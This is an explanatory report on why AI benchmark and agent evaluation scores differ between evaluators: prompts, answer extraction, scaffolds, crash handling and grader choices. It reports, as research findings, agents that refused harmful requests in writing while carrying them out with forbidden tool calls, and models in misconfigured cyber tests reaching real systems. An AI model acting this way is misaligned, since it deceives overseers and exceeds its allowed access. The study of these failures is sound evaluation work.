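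The guidance covers much less than the exercises did. It applies to automated tests of capability, such as GSM8K and SQuAD. It excludes tests of safeguards, even when software does the grading, so it doesn't cover the multilingual exercise. It also excludes tests of agents, although the Network says many of its recommendations apply to them too. The guidance leaves out propensity tests, assessments by specialists, and studies of uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's ability to do something. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result.

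The tests that the guidance leaves out provide much of the evidence on whether a model is dangerous, though it makes sense to start with automated capability tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever software can easily score. Some of the gaps may close soon. The Network plans to work on agents next, and in November 2026 NIST released a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February.

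### Why scoring has to match but prompts don't

The guidance calls for comparable scoring in every test but lets prompts and settings vary with the test's purpose. Suppose model X scores 73% with a standard prompt and 82% with the best prompt an evaluator can find for it, while model Y scores 76% and 79%. A company that will give every model the same simple instructions should prefer Y, but an evaluator worried about what a determined attacker could achieve should be more concerned about X. If the evaluator graded X more generously than Y, neither comparison would be valid.

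The rule mostly gives sensible answers when applied to the pilot. The institutes needed to extract GSM8K answers in the same way, but they could use different prompts for SQuAD as long as they explained why. Token limits are harder to classify. They affect how the model produces its answer, so the rule allows them to vary, yet they helped cause the error on GSM8K. Prompts can also interfere with scoring, because they influence the form of the answer the software has to read. Even when evaluators run the same grading code, they therefore need to check that it recognises correct answers equally well for every model, prompt and language.

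Secret tests will make it harder to find out why two scores differ. In the pilot, the institutes could share everything because the model and the questions were public. Singapore's written method looked almost the same as that of the US, and the institutes found the bug only by comparing code and logs. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. That is sensible for a test about biological weapons, but outsiders could then read the protocol and still be unable to rerun the test.

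## Why does one benchmark give different scores in different hands?

The institutes' 6.5-point gap on GSM8K came from a parsing rule and a token limit. Evaluators make several other choices that can change a score just as easily, even when the test is only a list of four-option multiple-choice questions.

### Six ways to change the mark

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right answer is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4". Option B is "only in the presence of insulin", and option C is "via hexokinase".

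An evaluator has to choose a prompt template, the fixed wording around each question. Some templates start by naming the subject, and some put the word "Choices" above the options. Details that a person would hardly notice can stop a model from giving a valid answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The prompt for one benchmark, CyberMetric, included the required answer format with a placeholder in it. One model copied the placeholder, another continued writing the instructions, and two mostly returned nothing. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder.

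The evaluator can also put worked examples, usually five for MMLU, before the real question. These show the model that it should reply with a letter, but they also make the prompt longer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found in *SafetyRepro* that their own software had cut off the end of long prompts, where the real question was, so the model sometimes answered without seeing it. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed individual scores by as much as 51 points.

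Scores also depend on whether the evaluator has the model pick each token partly at random or always take the most likely one. CyberMetric's paper specifies random choice, but its published code takes the most likely token. For a model called Primus-Merged, the two settings gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Berriche and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how well the model kept to the answer format, not to its knowledge.

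A tight output limit can distort scores far more than it did on GSM8K. SecEval, another of the cybersecurity benchmarks, allows five tokens, which is enough for an answer letter. But the cloud service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The software then searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few that happened to match the correct ones, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A third benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cut off output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so it never reached an answer, and removing the cutoff raised its score by 85.9 points.

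If the model finishes its reply, software still has to find the answer in it. Suppose the model replies to the glucose question with "B is tempting because insulin increases uptake, but GLUT4 does the transporting, so the answer is A."

| Extraction rule | Letter found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first A, B, C or D that stands alone | B | Wrong |
| Take the letter after "the answer is" | A | Right |
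| Accept only a reply that is a single letter | None | Wrong, or left out |

The first two rules give different scores to a reply that a biology teacher would accept. The benchmark SECURE uses a rule like the first, taking the first option letter it finds in an explanation, and Primus-Merged, which tends to explain its answers, scored 48 points below comparable models.

The last row also involves deciding whether to count a reply as wrong or drop the question from the total when the software can't find an answer. On one task in CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's own rule drops unreadable replies, so the model scored 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task again with a standard set-up, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

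An evaluator can score a model without reading its replies by having software compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives "The" a 60% probability of being the first token of its reply, "A" 20% and "B" 5%. If the model has to write a reply, it would probably start a sentence, and a strict extraction rule would mark it wrong. If the software compares only the four option letters, A has the highest probability and the model is marked correct.

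Which method gives the higher score can depend on the model. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when it wrote its answers and 86.6% when scored by probability, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen3.6 is 40 points ahead of Gemma-4 on written answers and 27 points behind by probability. Scoring by probability means evaluators don't have to extract answers from text, but it also stops a model from giving an invalid answer, which helps weak models. And developers of closed models don't always give outsiders access to the probabilities.

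### Three scores for LLaMA-65B

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, reran the benchmark with three sets of code. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results for eight models, three of which show the problem well.

| Code | What earns the mark | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
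|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | The model writes the right letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| Original code from Berkeley | The right letter is the most probable of the four | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| EleutherAI's harness | The right answer, written out in full, is the most probable of the four | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

A perfect copy of LLaMA-65B would have looked badly broken to anyone who tested it with EleutherAI's harness and compared the result with Meta's paper.

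There was no simple way to convert one score into another, because the gap varied by model. EleutherAI's harness scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the other code did, but Falcon-40B only 3 to 4 points lower, which put Falcon ahead. It scored GPT-NeoX-20B 7 or 8 points higher than the other code, which placed that model barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

When software compares full answers, their length can affect which one it picks, because the probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 50% and C 20%, and then gives each token of the text that follows a probability of 50%. If A's text has eight tokens and C's has four, the full answers have probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.25%. The software would pick C, even though the model gave the letter A a higher probability. If the software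 adjusted for length, it would pick A.

The three templates also differed slightly, and Hugging Face didn't measure the effect of each difference separately. But HELM and the Berkeley code gave LLaMA-65B scores within 0.1 points of each other despite their different templates. This suggests that the comparison of full answers was the main cause.

Volunteers resolved the discrepancy by rewriting EleutherAI's version of MMLU to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face began recalculating its leaderboard, though nobody had the authority to order this. Changing one widely used harness was enough to make many people's scores consistent, so the maintainers of such software are surprisingly powerful.

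But the agreement was only partial. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that the centre had moved away from the Berkeley method and expected models to write the letter of their answer. The centre gave every model the same five worked examples in each subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. The LLaMA case has since become a standard warning. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) still uses it, though it credits the 63.7 to the Berkeley code.

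### How often do ordinary settings reverse a comparison?

The LLaMA case involved three settings. Li and colleagues tried many more in May 2026, using three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. They chose five benchmarks related to alignment and varied four things:

- the prompt template, with four versions, one of which asked the model to reason first
- the randomness, with three levels
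- the number of worked examples, which was zero, three or five
- the scoring method, which used either written answers or probabilities

Randomness doesn't affect probability scoring, so there are 36 settings with written answers and 12 with probabilities, 48 in all. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark allows only the 12 probability settings. Across all the benchmarks and the three models, this comes to 612 combinations, which the researchers call cells.

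For each pair of models, they counted the settings in which the model that usually lost came out ahead. The table gives the least stable pair on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Settings that reversed the usual result | Rankings that appeared, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 23 of 48 (48%) | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 21 of 48 (44%) | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 17 of 48 (35%) | 5 |
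| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 14 of 48 (29%) | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 |

Three models can finish in six different orders, and on XSTest every one of them appeared. An evaluator who wanted a particular model to win, or a particular model to come last, could have found a reasonable-looking setting that did it. (The sixth order appeared only at the highest level of randomness. Without it, five remained.)

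Some of this instability comes from mixing two scoring methods that measure somewhat different things. With written answers alone, the reversal rate for TruthfulQA falls from 48% to 36%. With probabilities alone, it falls to zero, because all 12 settings rank the models in the same order. Agreeing to use probabilities would therefore have removed the disagreement on TruthfulQA, but not on every benchmark. On ToxiGen, the reversal rate would still have been 42%.

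Regulators and customers may care less about rankings than about whether a model passes. Suppose that a model reaches the pass mark in 12 of the 48 settings. An evaluator using one of those 12 will disagree with an evaluator using any of the other 36, which makes 12 × 36 = 432 pairs of settings that disagree. There are 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 pairs altogether, so two different settings chosen at random disagree 38% of the time. For n settings, of which a share p pass, the formula is

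disagreement = (2n / (n − 1)) × p × (1 − p)

With a pass mark of 50%, Qwen's results on TruthfulQA split this way, 12 to 36. Mistral's split 24 to 24, which gives the highest possible rate of disagreement, 51%. On ToxiGen and XSTest, every model scored above 50% in every setting, so nobody would have disagreed. Evaluators can disagree only when the pass mark falls inside the range of scores a model can get. That range can be wide, as with Qwen's scores on TruthfulQA, which ran from 14% to 69%.

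Many evaluators keep their harness's default settings rather than choosing settings at random, so Li and colleagues also ran Qwen through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect with the same nominal settings.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| BBQ | Not included | 91.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 |

The gap on BBQ is between only two harnesses, because the third didn't include the benchmark. Its causes are also hard to separate, because the harnesses compared different things, such as full answers in one and letters in another, and each drew its own sample of 300 questions, which may not have been the same. Still, two careful people could have reported the same model, benchmark and settings and got scores more than 20 points apart.

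The rates in this study shouldn't be applied to leading models. Li and colleagues tested three small models, compressed to run on consumer hardware, on one set of about 295 questions per benchmark. They picked the settings by hand and tested no closed models or jailbreaks. They also counted a lead of a single question as a win, so some of the reversals were probably between nearly tied models.

A smaller check tested larger versions of Qwen and Yi across four settings. Their scores on ToxiGen and XSTest varied by 7 points or less, much less than the small models' scores had, but their scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ still varied by 28 to 63 points. Better models seem to handle awkward prompts on some benchmarks, but not all.

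### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

The September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues is better evidence about models people use, since it included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It covered 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. The researchers found 15 kinds of fault, and every benchmark had at least two of them.

The largest effects are spectacular, but the typical ones are much smaller:

| Choice | Largest effect on a score | Median among affected models |
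|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule | 79.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Written answers or probabilities | 40.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Prompting style | 40 points | 7 points |

Changing the extraction rule barely affects most models' scores but badly distorts a few. An evaluator who checks a new set-up on only one or two familiar models could easily miss the distortion.

To see how the faults affected rankings, the researchers reran everything in a harness that made the same choices for every benchmark wherever the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse. All four models that their makers had specialised for cybersecurity fell three to seven places.

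MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so some of the shifts in rank could have been due to chance. To check, the researchers redrew the questions 5,000 times. Every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws.

The new rankings aren't definitive, however. The standard harness used an AI model to find and mark the answers, and Berriche and colleagues say other choices would have been defensible. The audit is strong evidence that these choices affect scores, but weaker evidence about which model is best.

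Two benchmarks can also disagree when they set nearly the same task. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether models can identify the group behind an attack, but their rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. CTI-Bench gives credit for a related group or another name for the same group, such as Fancy Bear for APT28, while AthenaBench marks each answer as either right or wrong.

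The researchers looked for nine settings in each of eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone.

### The chatbot a voter uses

Two evaluators who use the same questions and settings can still get different answers if they access the model in different ways. Developers offer many models both in a chatbot app and through an API, an interface for programmers. The app may add its own instructions, web search and safeguards.

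This caused a public dispute just before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group ran for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten.

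Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. It had reason to care about this, since its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) mentions safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information. According to McQue, the testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web interface.

If so, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. But "comparable" leaves the size of any difference unclear. Asking Claude the same questions by both routes on the same day, and publishing both error rates, would settle the point fairly easily.

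The same argument had come up in 2024 over a similar test, whose results the Las Vegas Sun carried. Experts had rated half of the models' answers inaccurate. The testers had used APIs, and Meta complained that Llama 2 was a model for developers, which the public wouldn't use for questions about elections. But some public web chatbots ran on Llama 2.

As with prompts, the right choice between the app and the API depends on the purpose of the test. Testing through the app shows what voters are told, while testing through the API may show what a model does with fewer protections. A report that gives only the model's name leaves readers to guess which one the evaluator used.

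### What better records can fix

The obvious remedy is to publish the settings along with the score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that collects results from many sources and shows what is missing from each. Each card shows who reported a result, whether the basic settings are included, how well the benchmark is documented, and whether other reports of the same result differ. It also links a loose claim, such as a GPT-5 score "on MATH", to the specific benchmark version and scoring rule used.

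The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the results it checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, the only basic settings are the temperature and the token limit. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

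For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the tool's threshold of 5%.

Those numbers may slightly overstate the problem. The tool relies on leaderboards and shared databases, so it may miss settings that a developer published somewhere else. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce a gap of that size on a benchmark with a few hundred questions. But a reader who has only the same public records would be missing the same settings.

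Better records would prevent many mistakes. If SecEval's score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 had appeared beside the 100% request failure rate, nobody would have taken the score for a measurement. Berriche and colleagues also recommend keeping the model's raw replies. Anyone who disagrees with an extraction rule can then rescore them without paying to run the model again, although testing a different prompt still requires new replies.

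But a list of settings isn't enough to reproduce a score. Li and colleagues gave three harnesses the same list and got TruthfulQA scores 21.7 points apart, because each harness makes further choices in its own code. An evaluator who wants others to reproduce a score also has to publish the code and its version.

Even a complete record leaves some questions open. It can't tell a reader whether a half-right answer deserves half a mark, and it doesn't correct a wrong answer key. Berriche and colleagues used an automated checker to examine 998 questions on which most models had disagreed with the key, and it found the key wrong in 238 of them. (These were the most suspicious questions, so the rate across whole benchmarks is presumably much lower.)

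Selective reporting is harder to deal with. Suppose Qwen's developer had run all 48 settings on TruthfulQA and published only the best result, 69%, with full details of the setup. Anyone could have repeated the test and confirmed that number without learning that the average across the settings was 54%.

Li and colleagues propose their own card, which reports the lowest, average and highest scores across a range of settings. They admit this can be gamed too, because a developer can choose a range in which its model does well. They think the card could serve as evidence in regulation only if someone other than the party making the claim were in charge of it.

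## Why do tests of AI agents split into variants more easily?

A model answers a multiple-choice question with a single reply, while an agent produces a run, a chain of actions that can last for hours. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the agent can use, when it has to stop and what counts as success, and two evaluators can differ on each of these decisions.

### What an agent test adds

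Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair an online shop that has stopped taking payments. The evaluator puts a copy of the shop's code in a sandbox. The model reads and edits files and runs the shop's own checks until it submits a repair. Software then tests whether a customer can pay.

The scaffold sits between the model and the sandbox. It controls how much of a long error message the model sees, how much the model remembers of what it did an hour ago, and whether a mistyped command ends the run or comes back with an explanation. The evaluator also has to choose:

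- the tools, such as a web browser or a program for searching code
- the sandbox, including its speed and any connection to the internet
- the limits on time, tokens and money
- the number of times the agent may try again
- the treatment of runs that crash

Eight two-way choices produce 256 versions of a multiple-choice test. If the scaffold and these five settings add six more two-way choices, the number rises to 16,384. The test also depends on isolation. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, a misconfigured environment let models reach real systems. An unintended internet connection makes the test different from the one the evaluator describes.

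Small differences also add up over a long run. If a task needs 50 steps in a row to go right, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36% of its runs, while one that does so 99% of the time will finish 61%. On a single question, the same improvement would add only one percentage point. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, but they often need the scaffold to show them the error first.

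### What to do with a crash

If the evaluator runs the shop test 100 times, the agent might succeed in 60 runs and fail in 20, while the other 20 crash before they finish.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every crash as a failure | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count only the crashes the agent caused, say 12 of the 20 | 60 / 92 | 65% |
| Drop every crash | 60 / 80 | 75% |

How a crashed run should be scored depends on why it crashed. The agent failed if it filled the disk with copies of its own files, but it did nothing wrong if the evaluator's server went down. Someone has to read the logs to tell which happened, and with thousands of runs, most people let the software apply one rule to every crash.

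The rule can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent succeeds 65 times, fails 30 times and crashes 5 times. It beats the first by 65% to 60% if crashes count as failures, but loses by 68% to 75% if crashed runs are excluded.

In May 2026, Masters and colleagues published an audit of how 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models handle failed, errored or skipped runs. None of the repositories shows the number of these runs beside the score. The researchers split one repository into two entries because its parts behaved differently. Of the resulting 51 entries, 31 drop failures without a visible count, 11 include them in the score without disclosure, and 9 log them somewhere that a reader of the score won't see.

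They also catalogued 37 cases in which two pieces of software report different results for the same evidence. Some concern success rates, and others concern cost or time. For example, two ways of counting the tokens in one request to Claude differ by a factor of two. If a test stops agents at a token limit, this difference could determine whether an agent finishes.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took results that others had already published and changed only the rule for scoring them.

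| Benchmark | Task | What changed | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short program | Code that checks the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA | Answer a science question | Code that reads the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | Whether a missing repair counts as a failure | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp | Find a fact on the web | Grader | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Serve a customer using tools | Grader | 16.9 |
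| MLE-Bench | Enter a machine-learning competition | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

Scores mostly shift more between test variants for agents than for models that give one answer. The largest shift is the least worrying because it comes from two different definitions of a pass. On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of submissions passed when a pass meant beating the median competitor, and 13.3% passed when it meant winning a gold medal. These rates shouldn't be expected to match, and clearly labeling them would prevent confusion.

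On τ-bench, switching graders reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result is more troubling because all the graders are meant to judge whether the agent did the job. One checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state, while others compare the agent's actions with an expected list. An agent that books the right flight through an unexpected series of actions could pass the database check and fail the comparison.

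On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two agents built on the same GPT-4o model depends on how missing repairs are scored. One agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other for 4. The gap is 15.6 points if a missing repair counts as a failure and 13.3 points if it doesn't.

The researchers could use only public results that at least two existing rules could score, so these six benchmarks aren't a random sample. The table is good evidence that scoring rules can matter a lot, but it doesn't show how much they matter on a typical benchmark.

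### Publishing the run along with the score

Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "rollout card", where a rollout is one run. The card records every run, including the task, the agent's actions, what the environment returned, the timing and whether the run crashed. It also names the rule used to calculate each published score and lists what that rule left out. With a card for the shop test, a reader could calculate the 60%, 65% or 75% score without paying to run the agent again.

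Researchers can also use old records to answer questions that nobody asked at the time. The published files of GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, include 4,855 cases in which the agent's written reply was safe. Masters and colleagues checked the agent's actions in these cases and found forbidden tool calls in 1,002 of them, or 21%. In nearly all of those, the agent refused the request in writing while also carrying it out.

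Even with the card, a developer can choose a flattering rule for its headline result. An evaluator who tests whether an agent can plan a biological attack can't publish the full record, though the card would at least list what is missing. A record also can't show what the model would have done with different tools or a different memory. Somebody has to run the model again in another scaffold to find out.

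### The same model in a different scaffold

SWE-bench Pro tests agents on long programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard scaffold, or harness, called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, according to leaderboard results collected in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). If a safety framework required new protections at a score of 50%, the choice of scaffold would decide whether Anthropic had to add them.

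Only 4.9 points separate the best and worst of the six leading models in SEAL, and changing the scaffold moved one model's score by almost twice that much. The effect was larger on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when evaluators moved it from a scaffold designed for programming to a general one. Sometimes a simpler scaffold works better. One company raised its agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

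Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between similarly capable models. This comparison depends heavily on the models being similar, because six models near the top will always have a narrow range of scores, and adding one weak model would widen it enormously. People are also more likely to publish a large scaffold effect than a small one. In the institutes' cyberattack exercise, changing one setting at a time from a common baseline mostly had small effects.

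*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses data from a public leaderboard with nine benchmarks, 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 29,923 runs. For each benchmark, the paper estimates how closely the rankings of the same models would agree under two different scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results.

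Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, and the one for CORE-Bench Hard from 0.631 to 0.947. Even so, the two intervals don't overlap, which is fairly strong evidence that scaffolds matter much more on some benchmarks than on others.

Rankings of complete agents were far more dependable, with reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore correctly rank one model in Claude Code above another model in SEAL, yet provide very little evidence about which model is better.

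### Why adding more tasks barely helps

A natural response to a shaky ranking is to use a bigger test. Hardy and colleagues show why this often fails. In their framework, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = V / (V + A/s + B/t + C/(s × t))

where s is the number of scaffolds and t the number of tasks. V measures the lasting differences between models. A measures how much the models' relative standing changes with the scaffold, B how much it changes with the task, and C the variation left over. More tasks shrink the terms that contain t, but they don't touch A/s.

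Suppose V and A are 1, B is 2 and C is 3. With one scaffold, the reliability is 0.48 with 50 tasks and rises only to 0.50 with unlimited tasks. If the evaluator instead uses two scaffolds and 25 tasks, which takes the same 50 runs per model, the reliability reaches 0.61.

The results for the real benchmarks are similar. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise its reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, the largest gain in reliability from adding tasks alone was about 0.10.

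Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks works better for ranking models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that the same number of tasks would give a reliability of 0.44 if drawn from one benchmark and 0.75 if drawn from all nine. This is less useful to an evaluator interested only in hacking, because customer service and scientific programming tasks can't replace hacking tasks. Testing the same models in more scaffolds would still help.

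### When the scaffold takes the test

A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. ComtradeBench tests whether agents can collect trade records from a data service designed to fail, return duplicates and include misleading rows. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 on it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

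The benchmark's scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which were the skills the benchmark was supposed to test. Its grader checked only whether the submission looked right, not whether the records matched the true ones, so a set of invented records got the same score as the correct set.

The researchers then left those jobs to the models and graded the records against the truth. Scores for eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models. Neither change would have been enough alone. With the old scaffold, every model submitted the same records, so even a perfect grader would have given them all the same score.

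ComtradeBench is an extreme case, and most benchmarks don't reward invented data. But the researchers conclude from it that a score describes the model only if the model makes the decisions the test is meant to measure. Otherwise, the evaluator should either let the model make those decisions or report the score as that of the whole system.

### One test, 23 scores

Even when evaluators agree on every setting, an agent's score can vary widely between runs. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks in which an agent picks from a large collection of tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of it with the same model and set-up. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

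If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two single runs of this test would differ by more than 5 points about half the time. Comparing averages of five runs instead would cut that to about one time in seven. An evaluator who gets 62% where a colleague got 74% may look for a hidden dependency that doesn't exist.

The spread comes partly from the agent, which takes different actions each time, and partly from the grader, a language model that writes a new list of criteria for every task on every run before it judges the result. The same behaviour can therefore pass on one run and fail on another. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't separate the two causes, but an evaluator could do so by saving one set of runs and grading it many times.

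Replacing the AI grader with fixed rules would make the grading repeatable, but not necessarily correct. The same researchers had experts check 496 grades from four agent benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with 92 of them, or 18.5%. Fixed rules had produced 51 of those 92 grades.

In one task, a customer cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the rule required "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In another, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. This counted as a pass because the rule required the database to stay unchanged.

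### Should every model get the same scaffold?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on it, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score came from a set-up adapted to the model's provider. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

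The two set-ups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
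|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A researcher would conclude that extra reasoning helps enormously when using the standard set-up, but that it makes almost no difference when using the adapted one. The adapted set-up also cost less at maximum effort, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had started this argument in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the new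 settings because its products do. OpenAI clearly benefits from them, but ARC Prize's own tests of the later model confirm the effect.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize had already given a more basic reason for excluding custom scaffolds, which is that the benchmark should measure the AI's intelligence and not that of the engineers who built a system around it. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. This result is a good argument against scaffolds built for particular games, but a weaker one against a memory setting that works the same way in every game.

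The two sides disagree about whether managing memory is part of the test. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to get by with its own visible notes. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so it sees removing that reasoning as changing the model under test. Under the condition that came out of ComtradeBench, both set-ups are legitimate as long as the score is reported with the right description.

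ARC Prize now reports and labels results from both set-ups, but readers comparing scores can miss the labels. Its results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column. Subtracting one from the other gives a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the standard set-up was about 55.

The choice of set-up can also change which model ranks first. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up, above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable's 97.72%, which presumably comes from the adapted set-up. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the order at the top could be partly luck.

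As with prompts, a safety evaluator has good reason to give each model the best scaffold available. A generic scaffold that limits a model to 17.5% when it could reach 98% would make a dangerous model look harmless. But there is no clear point at which to stop improving a scaffold. A developer's engineers can spend months on one for their own model, while an outside evaluator may have a week, so the difference between their scores would partly reflect how much time each had. A developer that hopes for a low score on a hacking test also has a reason to stop improving its scaffold early.

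A fixed scaffold removes that temptation and makes it easier to compare models from year to year. But it may suit one company's models better than another's, and it goes out of date as models change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues would accept either a single scaffold for all models or a grid that tests every model in several scaffolds, if evaluators disclose what they used. The grid gives the most information, but testing five models in four scaffolds takes 20 full evaluations instead of five.

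As a compromise that takes fewer resources, an evaluator can run each model twice, once in a common scaffold and once in the best scaffold the evaluator can build within a stated number of hours.

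## When is it harmful for everyone to use the same test?

If evaluators all used the same prompts, scaffolds and scoring rules, they could get the same score for the same model and still all be wrong, because matching scores would show only that they ran the test in the same way.

Suppose five evaluators each build a test for a dangerous capability, and each test misses the danger 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss it about 3 times in 10,000 (0.2⁵). If all five evaluators use the same test, they all miss it 20% of the time.

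### Separate tests can share a blind spot

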